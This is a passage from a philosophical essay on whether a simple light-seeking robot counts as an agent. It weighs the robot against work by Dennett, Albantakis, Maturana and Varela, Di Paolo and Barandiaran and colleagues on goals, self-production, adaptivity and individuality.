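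Without such a restriction, the theorem divides systems in a way that has little to do with agency. A stone that always stays put has a deterministic policy, so it is uniquely optimal for some environment. If staying put is the only thing it can do, it is uniquely optimal for every environment, because it has no other possible policy. But a robot whose wheels sometimes slip at random is not uniquely optimal for any environment. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means we can't identify agents just by looking for behaviour that is optimal for some goal. They present it as a challenge to methods like the Bayesian comparison of goals with mechanical rules. Such a method can still work, but only if it gives less weight to contrived goals before the behaviour is considered.

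### What the theorem leaves out

McGregor and colleagues' framework identifies the goals and beliefs that an observer can attribute to a system without inconsistency, but it doesn't rank them. They don't conclude that all such descriptions are equally good, and they acknowledge the lack of a ranking as a limitation, since Dennett thought the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others. They also doubt that it would often help to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They suggest that a ranking might come from taking account of the limits on a system's memory and computing power.

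An attributed goal can remain consistent over time. If a policy is optimal for an environment now, then after the next tick the rest of the policy will be optimal for an updated version of that environment. The observer updates it by Bayes' rule on what the system has sensed and done, but must also assume that success has not yet occurred. Suppose that a system needs to succeed only once and has probably done so already, but can't tell. If it has succeeded, action A would bring a second success. If it hasn't, it needs action B. It should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing to it. An observer who says that the robot wants to reach the lamp therefore doesn't have to invent a new goal at every tick. But the goal of doing exactly what its wiring makes it do also remains consistent, so requiring consistency doesn't rule that goal out.

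The framework also doesn't distinguish between two ways of thinking about the same fact. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without having any belief about whether the square of that number is 49. McGregor and colleagues attribute beliefs only to explain behaviour, and they don't claim that a system reasons about them in any particular form. This is a serious omission for people, because how they think about a problem often affects how long they take and what mistakes they make. It matters less for the robot, since nothing in its circuit distinguishes "toward the brighter side" from "away from the darker side".

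### Choosing a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent always depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices that an observer makes before answering the question. Each of the four choices corresponds to a condition of agency, and the paper takes these conditions largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. The table shows two ways of making each choice for the robot.

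| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system ends | At the outside of the chassis | At the circuit, with the wheels and battery outside |
| Which causes to consider when asking where an action starts | Battery, wiring and motors | The lamp and the person who moved it as well |
| What counts as really pursuing a goal | Correcting errors | Representing the goal |
| What counts as adapting | Any change in steering when the light changes | Only a change in the wiring or in *a* and *b* |

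Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr to show that a boundary can shift. When a person holds a stick, we might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Whether the robot adapts similarly depends on how we describe it. It adapts to the light in the sense that it turns left for one reading and right for another, but in another sense it never adapts, because it always responds to the same reading in the same way.

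Abel and colleagues think the choice about goals is perhaps the most important. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock can count as having the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a result from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what it is being rewarded for. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because no action is then worse than another. This resembles the imagined environment in which the system never succeeds. Observers need some further principle to rule such goals out, and Abel and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference point is arbitrary.

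Abel and colleagues give good reasons to think that an observer has to choose a frame, but it doesn't follow that the choice is arbitrary. The examples with the stick and the rock support the claim that the system doesn't dictate the choice, but not the stronger claim that no choice is better than another. Abel and colleagues write of "plausible" boundaries, which suggests that others are implausible, such as a boundary around the robot's left wheel and half of the lamp. They also suggest that future work could select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. If frames differ in that respect, some choices are better than others.

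The robot's speed also depends on a frame of reference. On the conveyor belt, it moved forward at 0.15 metres per second relative to the belt and backward at 0.05 metres per second relative to the room. Neither figure is its real speed. But once we choose the room as our frame, it is false that the robot is moving forward. We have a strong reason to choose the room if we want to know whether the robot will reach a lamp on the room's floor.

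Whether the broken thermostat has a goal depends on how it is broken. Suppose its dial is stuck at 20 degrees but everything else works. If we open a window on a cold day, the heating stays on longer and the room returns to 20 degrees. This thermostat corrects errors, so it has a goal in the thin sense, and it is broken only because we can't change that goal. Now suppose the heating is stuck at a level that happens to keep the room at 20 degrees in mild weather. When we open the window, the room gets cold and stays cold, so this thermostat doesn't have the goal. Abel and colleagues could reply that we chose a frame when we adopted the thin definition. We did, but we still had to open the window to find out which thermostat satisfied it.

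Both the stone and the robot are agents under a loose enough frame, and neither is under a strict enough one. If the frame requires powered correction, the robot is an agent and the stone is not. It is hard to think of a plausible frame under which only the stone is an agent, so some facts about how the two compare seem not to depend much on the frame.

### Patterns that anyone can find

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, even if nobody has thought of that description. His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. We can always send someone the picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. But if the picture consists of regular black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits.

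Suppose the robot makes 1,000 turns, 950 of them toward the lamp, and we want to send a record of the turns to someone who knows where the lamp was each time. Listing every turn as left or right takes 1,000 bits. We could instead send "toward the lamp, except on these turns" and a list of the 50 exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify each exception, so the list takes 500 bits, and the rule adds only a little. The robot's turning toward the lamp is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's test. If only half of its turns were toward a radio on the shelf, "it seeks the radio" would have 500 exceptions and would save nothing.

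The goal that McGregor and colleagues construct, "It wants to do exactly what its wiring does", looks short only because it doesn't describe the wiring. Dennett anticipates this kind of trick. We could name one of his pictures "F" and send just that letter, but if every possible picture had a name, the names would need to be about as long as the full list of dots. When we write out the robot's contrived goal in full, it has to include the whole rule that the wiring follows, so it is slightly longer than the mechanical description and predicts nothing extra. The theorem guarantees that every deterministic system has a goal description, but not that the description is worth using.

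The stone needs a different answer, because "it stays where it is" is a very short description of everything it does. The stone's behaviour has a real pattern, but saying that it *wants* to stay there makes the description longer without improving it. Dennett's test compares a description only with the full list of data, so a description that mentions a goal can pass even if the goal adds nothing. Showing that the goal adds something requires comparing the description with a mechanical rule, and for the robot the rule "turn toward the brighter side" did just as well as the description with a goal.

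Dennett has a much clearer case in the Game of Life, a simulation in which every cell of a grid is on or off. A single rule determines each cell's next state from the number of its eight neighbours that are on. If three are on, the cell will be on; if two are on, it stays as it is; otherwise, it will be off. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of such cells. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. But if we knew which groups of cells stood for which pieces and moves, we could work out a good chess move in our heads and use it to predict what the cells would do. Describing the computer as having a goal is far more efficient, even though nothing in this world is hidden or random. The robot's wiring fits into three short equations, so describing it as having a goal saves much less work.

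Dennett also explains how two people can describe the same behaviour differently without either being wrong. Suppose they bet on the robot's turns. One bets on the lamp every time and expects to lose 5 per cent of the bets. The other has noticed that most of the mistakes happen when the battery is low, and loses only 2 per cent but has to keep checking the battery. Both will make money, and whether the extra accuracy is worth the trouble depends on their purposes. Not every description succeeds. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling the patterns in astrology to others, but nobody ever has by betting on them.

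Dennett also allows for a deeper kind of disagreement, in which two observers agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. He says that no further fact about the machine has to settle the matter. For example, observers can disagree about whether the robot with film over one photocell is making an error at all. Davidson thought that rival interpretations of a person were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, two ways of stating the same facts. Dennett thinks they can differ more than that. Two interpreters of the same person may make different predictions about an important decision and still have equally good records in the long run. He accepts that the choice of pattern would then be up to the observer.

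His test leaves another question open, because an observer could find almost any pattern in an object by interpreting it in a complicated enough way. With a long enough table, we could match the tiny changes of temperature in a stone to the moves of a chess game. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion that measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system instantiates the pattern well, a short computer program should be enough to interpret it. The stone would fail this test for the chess game, because the table would have to contain the whole game. The robot would do much better, because interpreting its movements requires only the direction of the lamp and the direction of each turn.

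These replies answer the objection that any goal description is as good as any other. Once we define "facing the light", whether the robot tends to do it is a matter of fact, and so is how much the description simplifies our account of its behavior. The observer still has to decide how much error to accept, and sometimes what counts as an error. That much freedom seems tolerable in a scientific description. But the replies will not satisfy people who think that a real goal must be a goal *for* the system that has it.

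### Creatures with perfect scores

In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Larissa Albantakis makes this objection using artificial creatures called *animats*. Each animat could move left or right in a simulated world where blocks fell from above. It had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Its "brain" had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, each either on or off. The animats started with no connections between these elements. A program then favoured the animats that caught and avoided the most blocks correctly, and introduced random mutations into their descendants.

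The experiment evolved 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations each, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake. We can use the description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" to predict whether one of these animats will catch a block. Albantakis accepts that such descriptions are useful, but she thinks the reason we see intentions in the animats "lies within ourselves, not within the animats", in how our minds respond to their behaviour.

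One way to look for an animat's goal is to examine what its brain represents. Albantakis describes a measure of the information that the hidden elements and motors carry about the surroundings, beyond what the sensors register at that moment. A camera scores zero because it only copies what is in front of it. The robot would score zero too, since its motors respond only to the current readings. Larger animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits in a similar task. Albantakis's more basic objection is that the measure depends on an outside observer to decide which features of the surroundings to look for, and that even a high score wouldn't show that the animat used the information.

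Albantakis looks at how the parts of a brain affect one another. Of the 13 successful populations, six evolved brains with loops, in which elements can affect each other in both directions. In the other seven, signals ran only one way, from the sensors toward the motors. She analyses the brains with *integrated information theory*, which uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how much the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. To calculate Φ, one works out what each part's present state implies about the system's past and future states, and then how much of this information disappears when the system is divided in the way that loses the least. If signals run only one way, at least one part is unaffected by the others, and Φ is zero. Albantakis says that such a brain is only a cascade of switches and that any boundary we draw around it is arbitrary. A brain with the right kind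 of loop has a boundary where Φ is greatest, and she thinks this boundary doesn't depend on an observer.

If she is right, one of the choices that Abel and colleagues leave to the observer has an objective answer for some systems, but not for the robot. Its signals run only from the sensors to the wheels, so its circuit has a Φ of zero. The thin definition of a goal relies on a loop between the robot and the room, in which each turn changes the next light readings. That loop runs through the floor and the lamp's light. If we drew the boundary widely enough to include it, the system would be the robot together with the room, and the goal would no longer belong to the robot alone.

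Albantakis makes a substantial assumption about causation. To find out what causes what in a brain, she considers every state its elements could be in, including states the brain may never enter in normal use, and treats them all as equally likely. She needs this to separate causes from correlations. She also recognises that physics seems to have no place for this kind of causation if it contains only laws about how one state follows another. Someone who thinks that only the actual course of events exists will not accept that Φ reveals a boundary in nature.

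Her other main assumption is about consciousness. Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness, and Albantakis asks what causal structure a system would need to *experience* goals. It is reasonable to deny that the robot experiences any, but a thermostat engineer who says that the robot has the goal of facing the light isn't claiming that it experiences that goal. Albantakis and the engineer could agree on every fact about the robot and still use the word "goal" differently.

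They would disagree more seriously about what goals explain. Albantakis accepts that a brain without loops could in principle perform any task, given enough elements and time. Two animats could therefore behave identically in every situation even though only one had the structure she requires. On her view, having a goal of its own need not change what a system does. Brains with loops did have a practical advantage in a harder task, where the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. These animats evolved more integrated brains, which can do the same work with fewer elements and connections. This explains why evolution would favour loops, but it doesn't show that animats without them lack goals.

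Albantakis also goes too far when she places the reason for seeing goals entirely in the observer. The observer supplies the word "tries" in response to a pattern in the animat's behaviour. Populations that evolved perfect scores differed from the other 37 before anyone called the difference a goal. An animat that never moved would catch some small blocks by accident but miss others that a successful animat would catch.

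An engineer could probably give the robot some integration just by adding two wires so that each motor's controller slightly slowed the other. The robot would still turn toward the lamp, and it would be strange to say that the extra wires had turned an apparent goal into a real one. Albantakis wouldn't say so either, since she thinks even the animats with loops are far from having goals of their own. She expects such goals to require an enormous number of mechanisms, and she leaves open what kind of structure would be enough.

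## Whether agency requires self-production

Albantakis looked for what a real goal requires in how the parts of a brain affect one another, while theorists of life have looked in how an organism keeps itself in existence. Their central idea is *autopoiesis*, or self-production. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), by the Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela, treats it as the defining feature of living things. If only a thing that produces itself can be an agent, the robot isn't one, even if it reliably turns toward the lamp.

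### How a cell produces itself

A simple cell produces itself in a cycle:

1. Nutrients pass in through the membrane.
2. A network of chemical reactions, the cell's metabolism, turns the nutrients into new molecules.
3. Some of the new molecules are catalysts, which keep the same reactions going fast enough.
4. Others go into the membrane and replace molecules that have broken down.
5. The membrane holds the catalysts and their raw materials close enough together to react, so the metabolism can continue.

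If the metabolism stopped, the membrane would fall apart. If the membrane burst, the chemicals would drift into the surrounding water and most of the reactions would stop. Each maintains the other, and nothing outside the cell has to assemble either.

Tomczyk gives the general definition of an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make components. These components continually regenerate the network and mark the system off as a unit. A cell, for example, can replace every molecule over time and still be the same cell. Stafford Beer, a cybernetician who wrote a preface for *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, compares this to a *homeostat*, a device that holds some important quantity within limits. An autopoietic system holds its own organisation steady, as a thermostat does the temperature of a room.

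The robot is not autopoietic, or self-producing. Its battery drives its motors and its motors turn its wheels, but no part of it makes or repairs any other part. The loop between its turns and its light readings doesn't change the photocells or wires. If a photocell burns out, it won't work again until someone replaces it. Even a robot that built other robots wouldn't be autopoietic unless the things it built also kept it going.

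### What Maturana and Varela thought about purpose

The founders of the theory denied that producing itself gives a cell purposes. In his introduction to the book, Maturana calls any attempt to characterise living systems by purpose or function a failure from the start, because saying what something is for means referring to something beyond it. He wanted to describe what makes a living system autonomous without referring to anything else. The chapter on the subject is titled "Dispensability of Teleonomy" (*teleonomy* is a biologist's word for the apparent purposefulness of living things), and it begins with a section called "Purposelessness". Beer thinks the chapter completely justifies a view he already held, that observers bring in purpose to explain how a system settles into equilibrium.

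Maturana illustrates the observer's role with two groups of builders. One group has a book that describes the house it is to build, so the workers know what they are aiming at. In the other group, each worker has a copy of a book of instructions for a process of changing relationships. The book never describes a house, but one results if the workers carry out the process under the right conditions. Maturana says only the observer knows that this result is a house. He thinks genes and nervous systems work this way, while people typically design things the first way.

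The robot's builder knew that it was supposed to face the light, as the first group knew about the house. But nothing in the wiring describes facing the light, just as nothing in the second group's instructions describes the house. If lacking an inner description meant that the robot had no goal, a developing embryo would have no goal either.

The original theory also doesn't use self-determined behaviour to separate organisms from machines. Maturana (1978), in *Biology of Language*, argues that every system science can study is *structure-determined*, meaning that outside events can trigger a change in it, but its own structure determines what the change will be. A lamp makes this robot turn toward it, but would make a robot with straight wires turn away. If the lamp determined the response, both robots would respond the same way. *Living Systems* (Villalobos and Ward, 2015) quotes Maturana's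 example of a tape recorder, in which pressing the button starts the machine but doesn't determine how it plays.

The original theory therefore doesn't imply that a bacterium has goals and the robot has none. On that theory, the bacterium's goals are part of an observer's description, and an observer can describe the robot in the same way. Treating the two differently requires a further premise that connects self-production with purpose. Such a premise may still be true, because Maturana and Varela may have been mistaken about purpose, and Varela later changed his mind about it.

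### From self-production to adaptivity

In "Life after Kant" (2002), Varela and the biologist Andreas Weber argued that self-production does give an organism a purpose of its own. They drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose reasoning also appears in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's "Defining Agency" (2009). Unlike a stone, an organism must keep its metabolism running to go on existing, so it always has something to do. Jonas concluded that for a metabolising thing, "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". On this view, sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, independently of any observer.

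Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote "Defining Agency", had already found a gap in this argument in "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005). At any moment the network is either producing itself or has stopped, with no degrees in between. Self-production may therefore explain why continuing differs from stopping, but not why one condition is better than another for an organism that is alive.

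Suppose a cell can replace up to 12 membrane molecules a second and normally loses 5. If acid in the water raises the loss to 11, the cell survives, but at 13 its membrane slowly thins and eventually breaks. At 11 the cell is in danger, but it may have no way to detect the danger or respond to it. Such a cell produces itself, yet it behaves the same way in risky conditions as it does in clean water.

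Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*. An adaptive system detects when its condition is approaching a limit beyond which it can't survive, and acts to reverse the trend. A bacterium is adaptive if it swims away from the acid while its membrane is still intact. Unlike self-production, adaptivity comes in degrees, since one organism may detect more kinds of danger than another or respond to them earlier. Di Paolo also used adaptivity to define when an action begins and ends. The action begins when the system senses its condition worsening, continues while a mechanism counters the trend, and ends when the trend has reversed and the mechanism switches off.

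The cell in the acid holds its organisation steady up to the point where it fails. To regulate itself in Di Paolo's sense, it would have to respond to getting close to that point. So although a homeostat regulates something, Beer's comparison with one doesn't show that the original theory already included this kind of regulation. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, agree with other critics that the theory didn't develop its account of adaptive interaction far enough.

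### Regulation without self-production

If Di Paolo's correction is right that self-production alone doesn't explain the difference between better and worse, and that regulation does, why should agency still require self-production? Many things, such as thermostats, regulate without producing themselves.

Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity handles the thermostat well, because it concerns the limits of a system's own survival. The thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, but its survival doesn't depend on that temperature in any ordinary weather, so it isn't adaptive in this sense. Neither is the robot, which regulates its heading but would last just as long if it faced the wall.

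An engineer could change this quite easily, however. Suppose we put a charging plate on the floor around the lamp, and add a circuit that makes the robot less sensitive to sound as its battery runs down. When the battery is low, the circuit halves b, from 0.015 to 0.0075. In the original example with the louder loudspeaker, the robot turned right, away from the noise and the lamp. With a low battery, the same readings (a difference of 2 in light and 4 in sound) give

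turning rate = [0.02 × 2 − 0.0075 × 4] / 0.10 = 0.1 radians per second

The robot now turns left, toward the lamp and the charging plate, despite the noise. As the battery fills, b rises again and the noise drives the robot away. This whole sequence matches Di Paolo's description of an action. The robot detects that it is nearing a limit on its own operation, acts to avoid it, and stops when the danger has passed, though it still doesn't make or repair any of its parts.

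A defender of the life requirement could object that a flat battery isn't death, because someone can recharge the robot next year but nobody can restart a bacterium whose membrane has dissolved. This difference is real, but it is a difference in *precariousness*, the condition of a system that would cease to exist if its own activity stopped. A system could be precarious without making its own parts.

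The defender could object instead that the engineer added the battery circuit from outside, whereas a bacterium's regulation grows out of the chemistry it protects. That is usually so, and it may explain why regulation appeared in living things long before anyone built a thermostat. But where regulation first came from doesn't settle what a thing needs in order to have it. The rewired robot's behaviour fits the description of adaptivity, so the objection has to rest on how the robot is organised.

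### Three conditions of agency

Barandiaran and colleagues try to say what that organisation has to be. They roughly describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment, and they derive three conditions from this description. *Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the system, and not just the environment, is a source of their interactions. *Normativity* means that the system regulates what it does by its own norms. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple systems.

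They test the conditions on five cases, none of them a robot. The table gives their verdicts, with the original robot added in the last row.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis, as water seeps through its membrane | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with tremors from Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No | No |
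| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food, in a way that depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot | No | Doubtful | No | No |

The robot fails the condition of individuality because it doesn't create or maintain its own boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people treat a robot as a single thing because its structure holds its parts together and because the whole performs in a way that its designer finds useful. They compare the second reason with calling a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp a "workplace". The items form a system only because someone uses them together. They argue that an agent can't get its identity this way, because the observer who supplies it must have an identity too. If that identity also came from an observer, the series of observers would never end.

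The argument shows that some things must be individuals without anyone's help, but not that every agent must be. The engineer who draws a line around the robot is an individual in her own right, so nobody else has to draw a line around her. The line she draws isn't arbitrary either, because lifting the robot by one wheel lifts the rest of it but not the lamp.

Asymmetry is harder to judge. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider whether an agent must supply the energy for what it does. The robot would pass, since its battery drives the wheels, but a bird gliding on the wind would fail, although it is steering. They then consider whether statistics could identify the source of a movement. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in nearly the same way, so measurements of the fall would hardly reveal which of them acted. Their solution is to look for *modulation*, in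 which the system changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment. They write this as three equations, which in simplified notation are

rate of change of S = F(S, E), under conditions Q

rate of change of E = G(S, E), under conditions Q

change in p = H(S), during an interval T

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and p is one or more of the conditions in Q. In the first two equations, the system and environment affect each other. The third is asymmetric, because the system alters a condition that the environment typically doesn't. For the diver, S includes the tension in her leg muscles. When she jumps, p changes from standing on rock to falling freely, and from then on the first two equations describe a very different interaction.

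For the robot, the result depends on what we count as a condition. If we treat its heading as another variable that changes along with the light readings, the robot has no modulation, because a, b and the rest of the wiring stay the same. If we treat its heading as a condition that determines how much light reaches each photocell, every turn is a modulation, and the stationary lamp does nothing comparable. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers often have this choice and say they would like a more principled test, but they conclude that a loop between sensing and moving isn't enough by itself. The robot with the battery circuit does better because the state of its battery changes b, which is a condition of its interaction with the room under either treatment.

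The condition of normativity excludes tremors. A person with a tremor is an individual and the movements come from her own body, but they aren't governed by any norm of hers. Barandiaran and colleagues also point out that an agent can fail at what it is doing, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. When the robot with film over its photocell settles at the wrong angle to the lamp, it fails only relative to what the builder or an onlooker expects, and the angle makes no difference to whether the robot keeps running. Swimming away from sugar could kill a bacterium, so the standard by which it fails comes from what it needs to survive.

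They say that we shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it satisfies only norms that someone has imposed on it from outside. An agent's behaviour must also affect how well it maintains its own organisation, so that it benefits or suffers from what it does. The original robot doesn't meet this requirement. The version that steers to its charger partly meets it, because it stops running if it steers badly, but its steering doesn't maintain its motors or chassis.

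Barandiaran and colleagues think that an agent must act as a whole, and that a subsystem following a fixed rule is more like an external constraint on the agent than part of its agency. The robot's crossed wires are such a subsystem, but so is a reflex, which helps keep an animal alive while working independently of most of the animal. They raise this difficulty themselves and leave the status of reflexes open. If a blink counts as the animal's action because it protects the animal, then a fixed mechanism can be enough for action, provided it serves the right kind of whole. Otherwise, much of what simple organisms do may not count as action either.

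### Agents that are not alive

All three conditions exclude the original robot or cast doubt on it, but none of them refers to life. In brief, the full definition of an agent in "Defining Agency" requires a network of processes that each depend on another, help to keep another going, and would run down if separated. The network must also adjust its dealings with the environment in ways that help to maintain it. Metabolism satisfies this, but Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of their position, which requires an agent to have a metabolism, is therefore stricter than the paper.

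Tomczyk develops this point by arguing that two kinds of system can meet the conditions without being alive as wholes. One is a person closely coupled with a tool, such as someone working out a problem with a computer, where each step on the screen affects the next step in the person's thinking and vice versa. The other is a group of people. She cites the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue, whose members hold one another to a norm that none could enforce alone.

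Groups are a difficult case, because a group doesn't produce its members. The systems theorist John Mingers objects that people come from biological processes outside the group and can leave it whenever they like. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this problem by treating acts of communication, not people, as the parts of a social system, since one communication gives rise to another. Mingers replies that Luhmann never properly explains how communications arise from the people who communicate.

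Even if groups qualify, Tomczyk's examples support only the conclusion that an agent need not be alive as a whole. They don't support the much stronger conclusion that an agent need not contain anything alive, since every example includes living people, and she says that these people make the system meet the conditions. She leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment, though she remarks that their designers always set their boundaries.

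Suppose a blind man finds the sunny side of his room by following the sound of the robot's wheels. By Tomczyk's reasoning, the man and the robot might together be an agent, with the man supplying the need for warmth and the robot the steering. If he goes out and leaves the robot running, it steers exactly as before, but her argument no longer applies to it.

She also describes the enactive account, the theory of mind that grew out of autopoiesis, as treating self-production as necessary but not sufficient. This seems to conflict with her claim that biological life isn't necessary, but the two are compatible if "self-production" covers more than chemistry, as it does in Varela's later notion of *autonomy*, which generalises autopoiesis to other kinds of system. Tomczyk expects that if anyone ever builds an artificial agent, it will work just like a living organism without being biologically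 alive. On that view, the robot falls short because it lacks an organisation so far found only in living things and perhaps in systems that contain them, not because it is made of metal and plastic.

### Habits in place of metabolism

*Sensorimotor autonomy* is an attempt to describe such an organisation without metabolism. The idea is that patterns of sensing and moving can sustain themselves and one another, much as the reactions in a cell do. A violinist's practice keeps her fingers supple, and supple fingers make practice enjoyable enough to continue. If she stops for a few years, the habit may die even though she is healthy. A habit therefore needs different conditions to survive than the body does, and a person may act to protect the habit as well as the body. Barandiaran and colleagues mention the stability of habits and the coherence of behaviour as possible sources of such norms.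 In 2009 they called this line of research almost unexplored and thought it was where robots had a chance of meeting a strong definition of agency.

They don't work out an example, but a small change to the robot is enough to test the idea. Suppose that its sensitivity to light, a, fades when the robot doesn't use it. Every minute it loses a tenth of its value, and it gains 0.002 if the robot has spent that minute facing the lamp:

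next value of a = 0.9 × a + 0.002 (facing the lamp)

next value of a = 0.9 × a (otherwise)

When a is at its usual value of 0.02, the loss and the gain are both 0.002, so a stays the same for as long as the robot faces the lamp. A high a keeps the robot facing the lamp, which in turn keeps a high. If someone covers the lamp, a falls to about 0.0096 after seven minutes and to just under 0.002 after 22. We assume that below 0.002 the signal is too weak to affect the motors. If someone uncovers the lamp before a falls that low, the robot turns toward it and the habit recovers. After that, the robot won't turn toward the lamp even in full light, and only an accident could revive the habit.

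This habit maintains itself, but like the cell in the acid, it fades toward its limit without doing anything to prevent this. We could make it adaptive by adding a circuit that sends the robot round the room in wide loops whenever *a* falls below 0.01. If the lamp is only hidden behind a screen, the robot will probably find it in time. The search is then a response to a threat, and it protects the habit of turning to the light, not the robot's body.

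Read literally, the definition in "Defining Agency" seems to include this robot. Its steering and its sensitivity would each run down without the other, and the search helps to maintain both. Barandiaran and colleagues could object that the search follows a fixed rule in one small circuit, when the regulation ought to come from the system as a whole. They might also say that a single habit is too little to make up an individual, and that they had in mind many interdependent habits, like a person's. Both objections are reasonable, but neither involves metabolism or life. They concern how the habits are organized, which an engineer could in principle work on.

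### A circle has no direction

Villalobos and Ward doubt that this style of argument can account for goals at all. They criticize the branch of enactivism that builds on autopoiesis, mainly as the philosopher Evan Thompson presents it. Thompson says that a bacterium swimming toward sugar forms a closed loop in which its sensing and its movement depend on each other. The loop involves only some features of the surroundings. Thompson thinks these facts explain how sugar becomes food *for* the bacterium, although nothing about a sugar molecule by itself makes it food.

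Villalobos and Ward reply that a circular process gives us no reason to say that one part of it aims at another. We can say where an arrow begins, where it ends and what it points at, but we can't do this with a circle. An observer may prefer to start with the sensing and end with the movement, but could equally well start with the movement. They think people see the loop as pointing at the environment because people observe it from there.

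The bacterium's selective response to its surroundings doesn't establish directedness either. A candle flame depends on oxygen but not on nitrogen, yet nobody concludes that it is looking for oxygen or values it. Villalobos and Ward allow that a closed loop and a selective response might together amount to directedness, even though neither does alone. But they want an explanation of how, and they say that enactivists haven't given one.

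This criticism gives some support to the claim that the robot has goals, because the robot has both features. Its sensing and moving form a loop through the room, and it responds to light and sound but not to the colour of the carpet. If those features are enough to give a bacterium goals, they are enough to give the robot goals too. If they aren't enough, the bacterium's loop is no evidence that it has goals and the robot doesn't.

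But Villalobos and Ward go too far when they say that any direction must come from something other than the dynamics of the loop. The robot's loop is equally circular with straight or crossed wires, but the wiring determines whether the robot settles facing the lamp or facing away. That difference is in the dynamics, and no observer chooses it. The loop gets its direction from correction, not closure, at least in the sense that the thin definition of a goal requires. Villalobos and Ward could answer that a stable heading is a relation between robot and lamp, which no more points from the robot to the lamp than from the lamp to the robot. But only the robot turns to restore that heading, whether we knock the robot or move the lamp.

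They also say that they are leaving adaptivity aside. Their argument therefore works against views that derive goals from closed loops alone, but it doesn't address Di Paolo's proposal that goals come from regulation in response to danger.

### Five systems compared

The table compares the robot with a flame, a thermostat, a cell that only produces itself, and a swimming bacterium. "Regulation" means correcting a condition when it leaves a certain range, and "steering by perception" means using what the system senses to guide its movement.

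| System | Self-production | Regulation | Steering by perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | In part | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, of the room's temperature | No |
| The robot | No | Yes, of its heading | Yes |
| Minimal self-producing cell | Yes | No | No |
| Swimming bacterium | Yes | Yes, including conditions for its own survival | Yes |

The flame is marked "in part" because it keeps itself going, with its heat melting the wax that feeds it, but it makes neither the wick nor a boundary of its own. The minimal cell is a theoretical case, since real cells usually have some way to regulate their internal processes. Its row depends on Di Paolo's claim that a system could produce itself without being adaptive.

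The robot and the bacterium, the two "Yes" entries in the right-hand column, use different methods. A bacterium swims forward while the sugar is getting stronger and tumbles at random when it isn't. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium encounters only a series of stronger and weaker concentrations, with no layout in space. The robot compares left with right at a single moment, so in this respect it registers more about where things are than the bacterium does. But the bacterium has to compare the present with the recent past, which the robot can't do because it has no memory.

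According to the table, self-production and regulation can each occur without the other. The thermostat and the robot regulate without producing themselves, while the minimal cell produces itself without regulating. In these five cases, steering accompanies regulation rather than self-production. So if an agent only has to steer toward a goal in the thin sense by its own activity, it doesn't have to produce itself. By that standard, the robot is an agent and the minimal cell isn't, although only the cell is a candidate for being alive.

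Someone who thinks that agency requires life can accept every entry in the table and still reject this conclusion by denying that the robot and the bacterium do the same kind of regulating. The bacterium regulates conditions on which its own existence depends, while the robot regulates an angle that matters only to the people who built it or use it. On this view, a system that corrects an error has a goal only if the error is bad for the system itself. The robot with the charging plate partly challenges this view, because it corrects something on which its own running depends. Someone who holds the view then has to explain why running down is bad for a bacterium but not for a robot.

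## Whose goals they are

One possible explanation is that only the owner is worse off when the robot runs down. On this view, the goal of facing the light belongs to the engineer who crossed the wires, and the robot just carries it out, whereas nobody gave the bacterium its goals. Someone can therefore accept that the robot has a goal in the thin sense and still object that it is a *derived goal*, one the robot has only because a designer or user supplied it.

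### Original and derived intentionality

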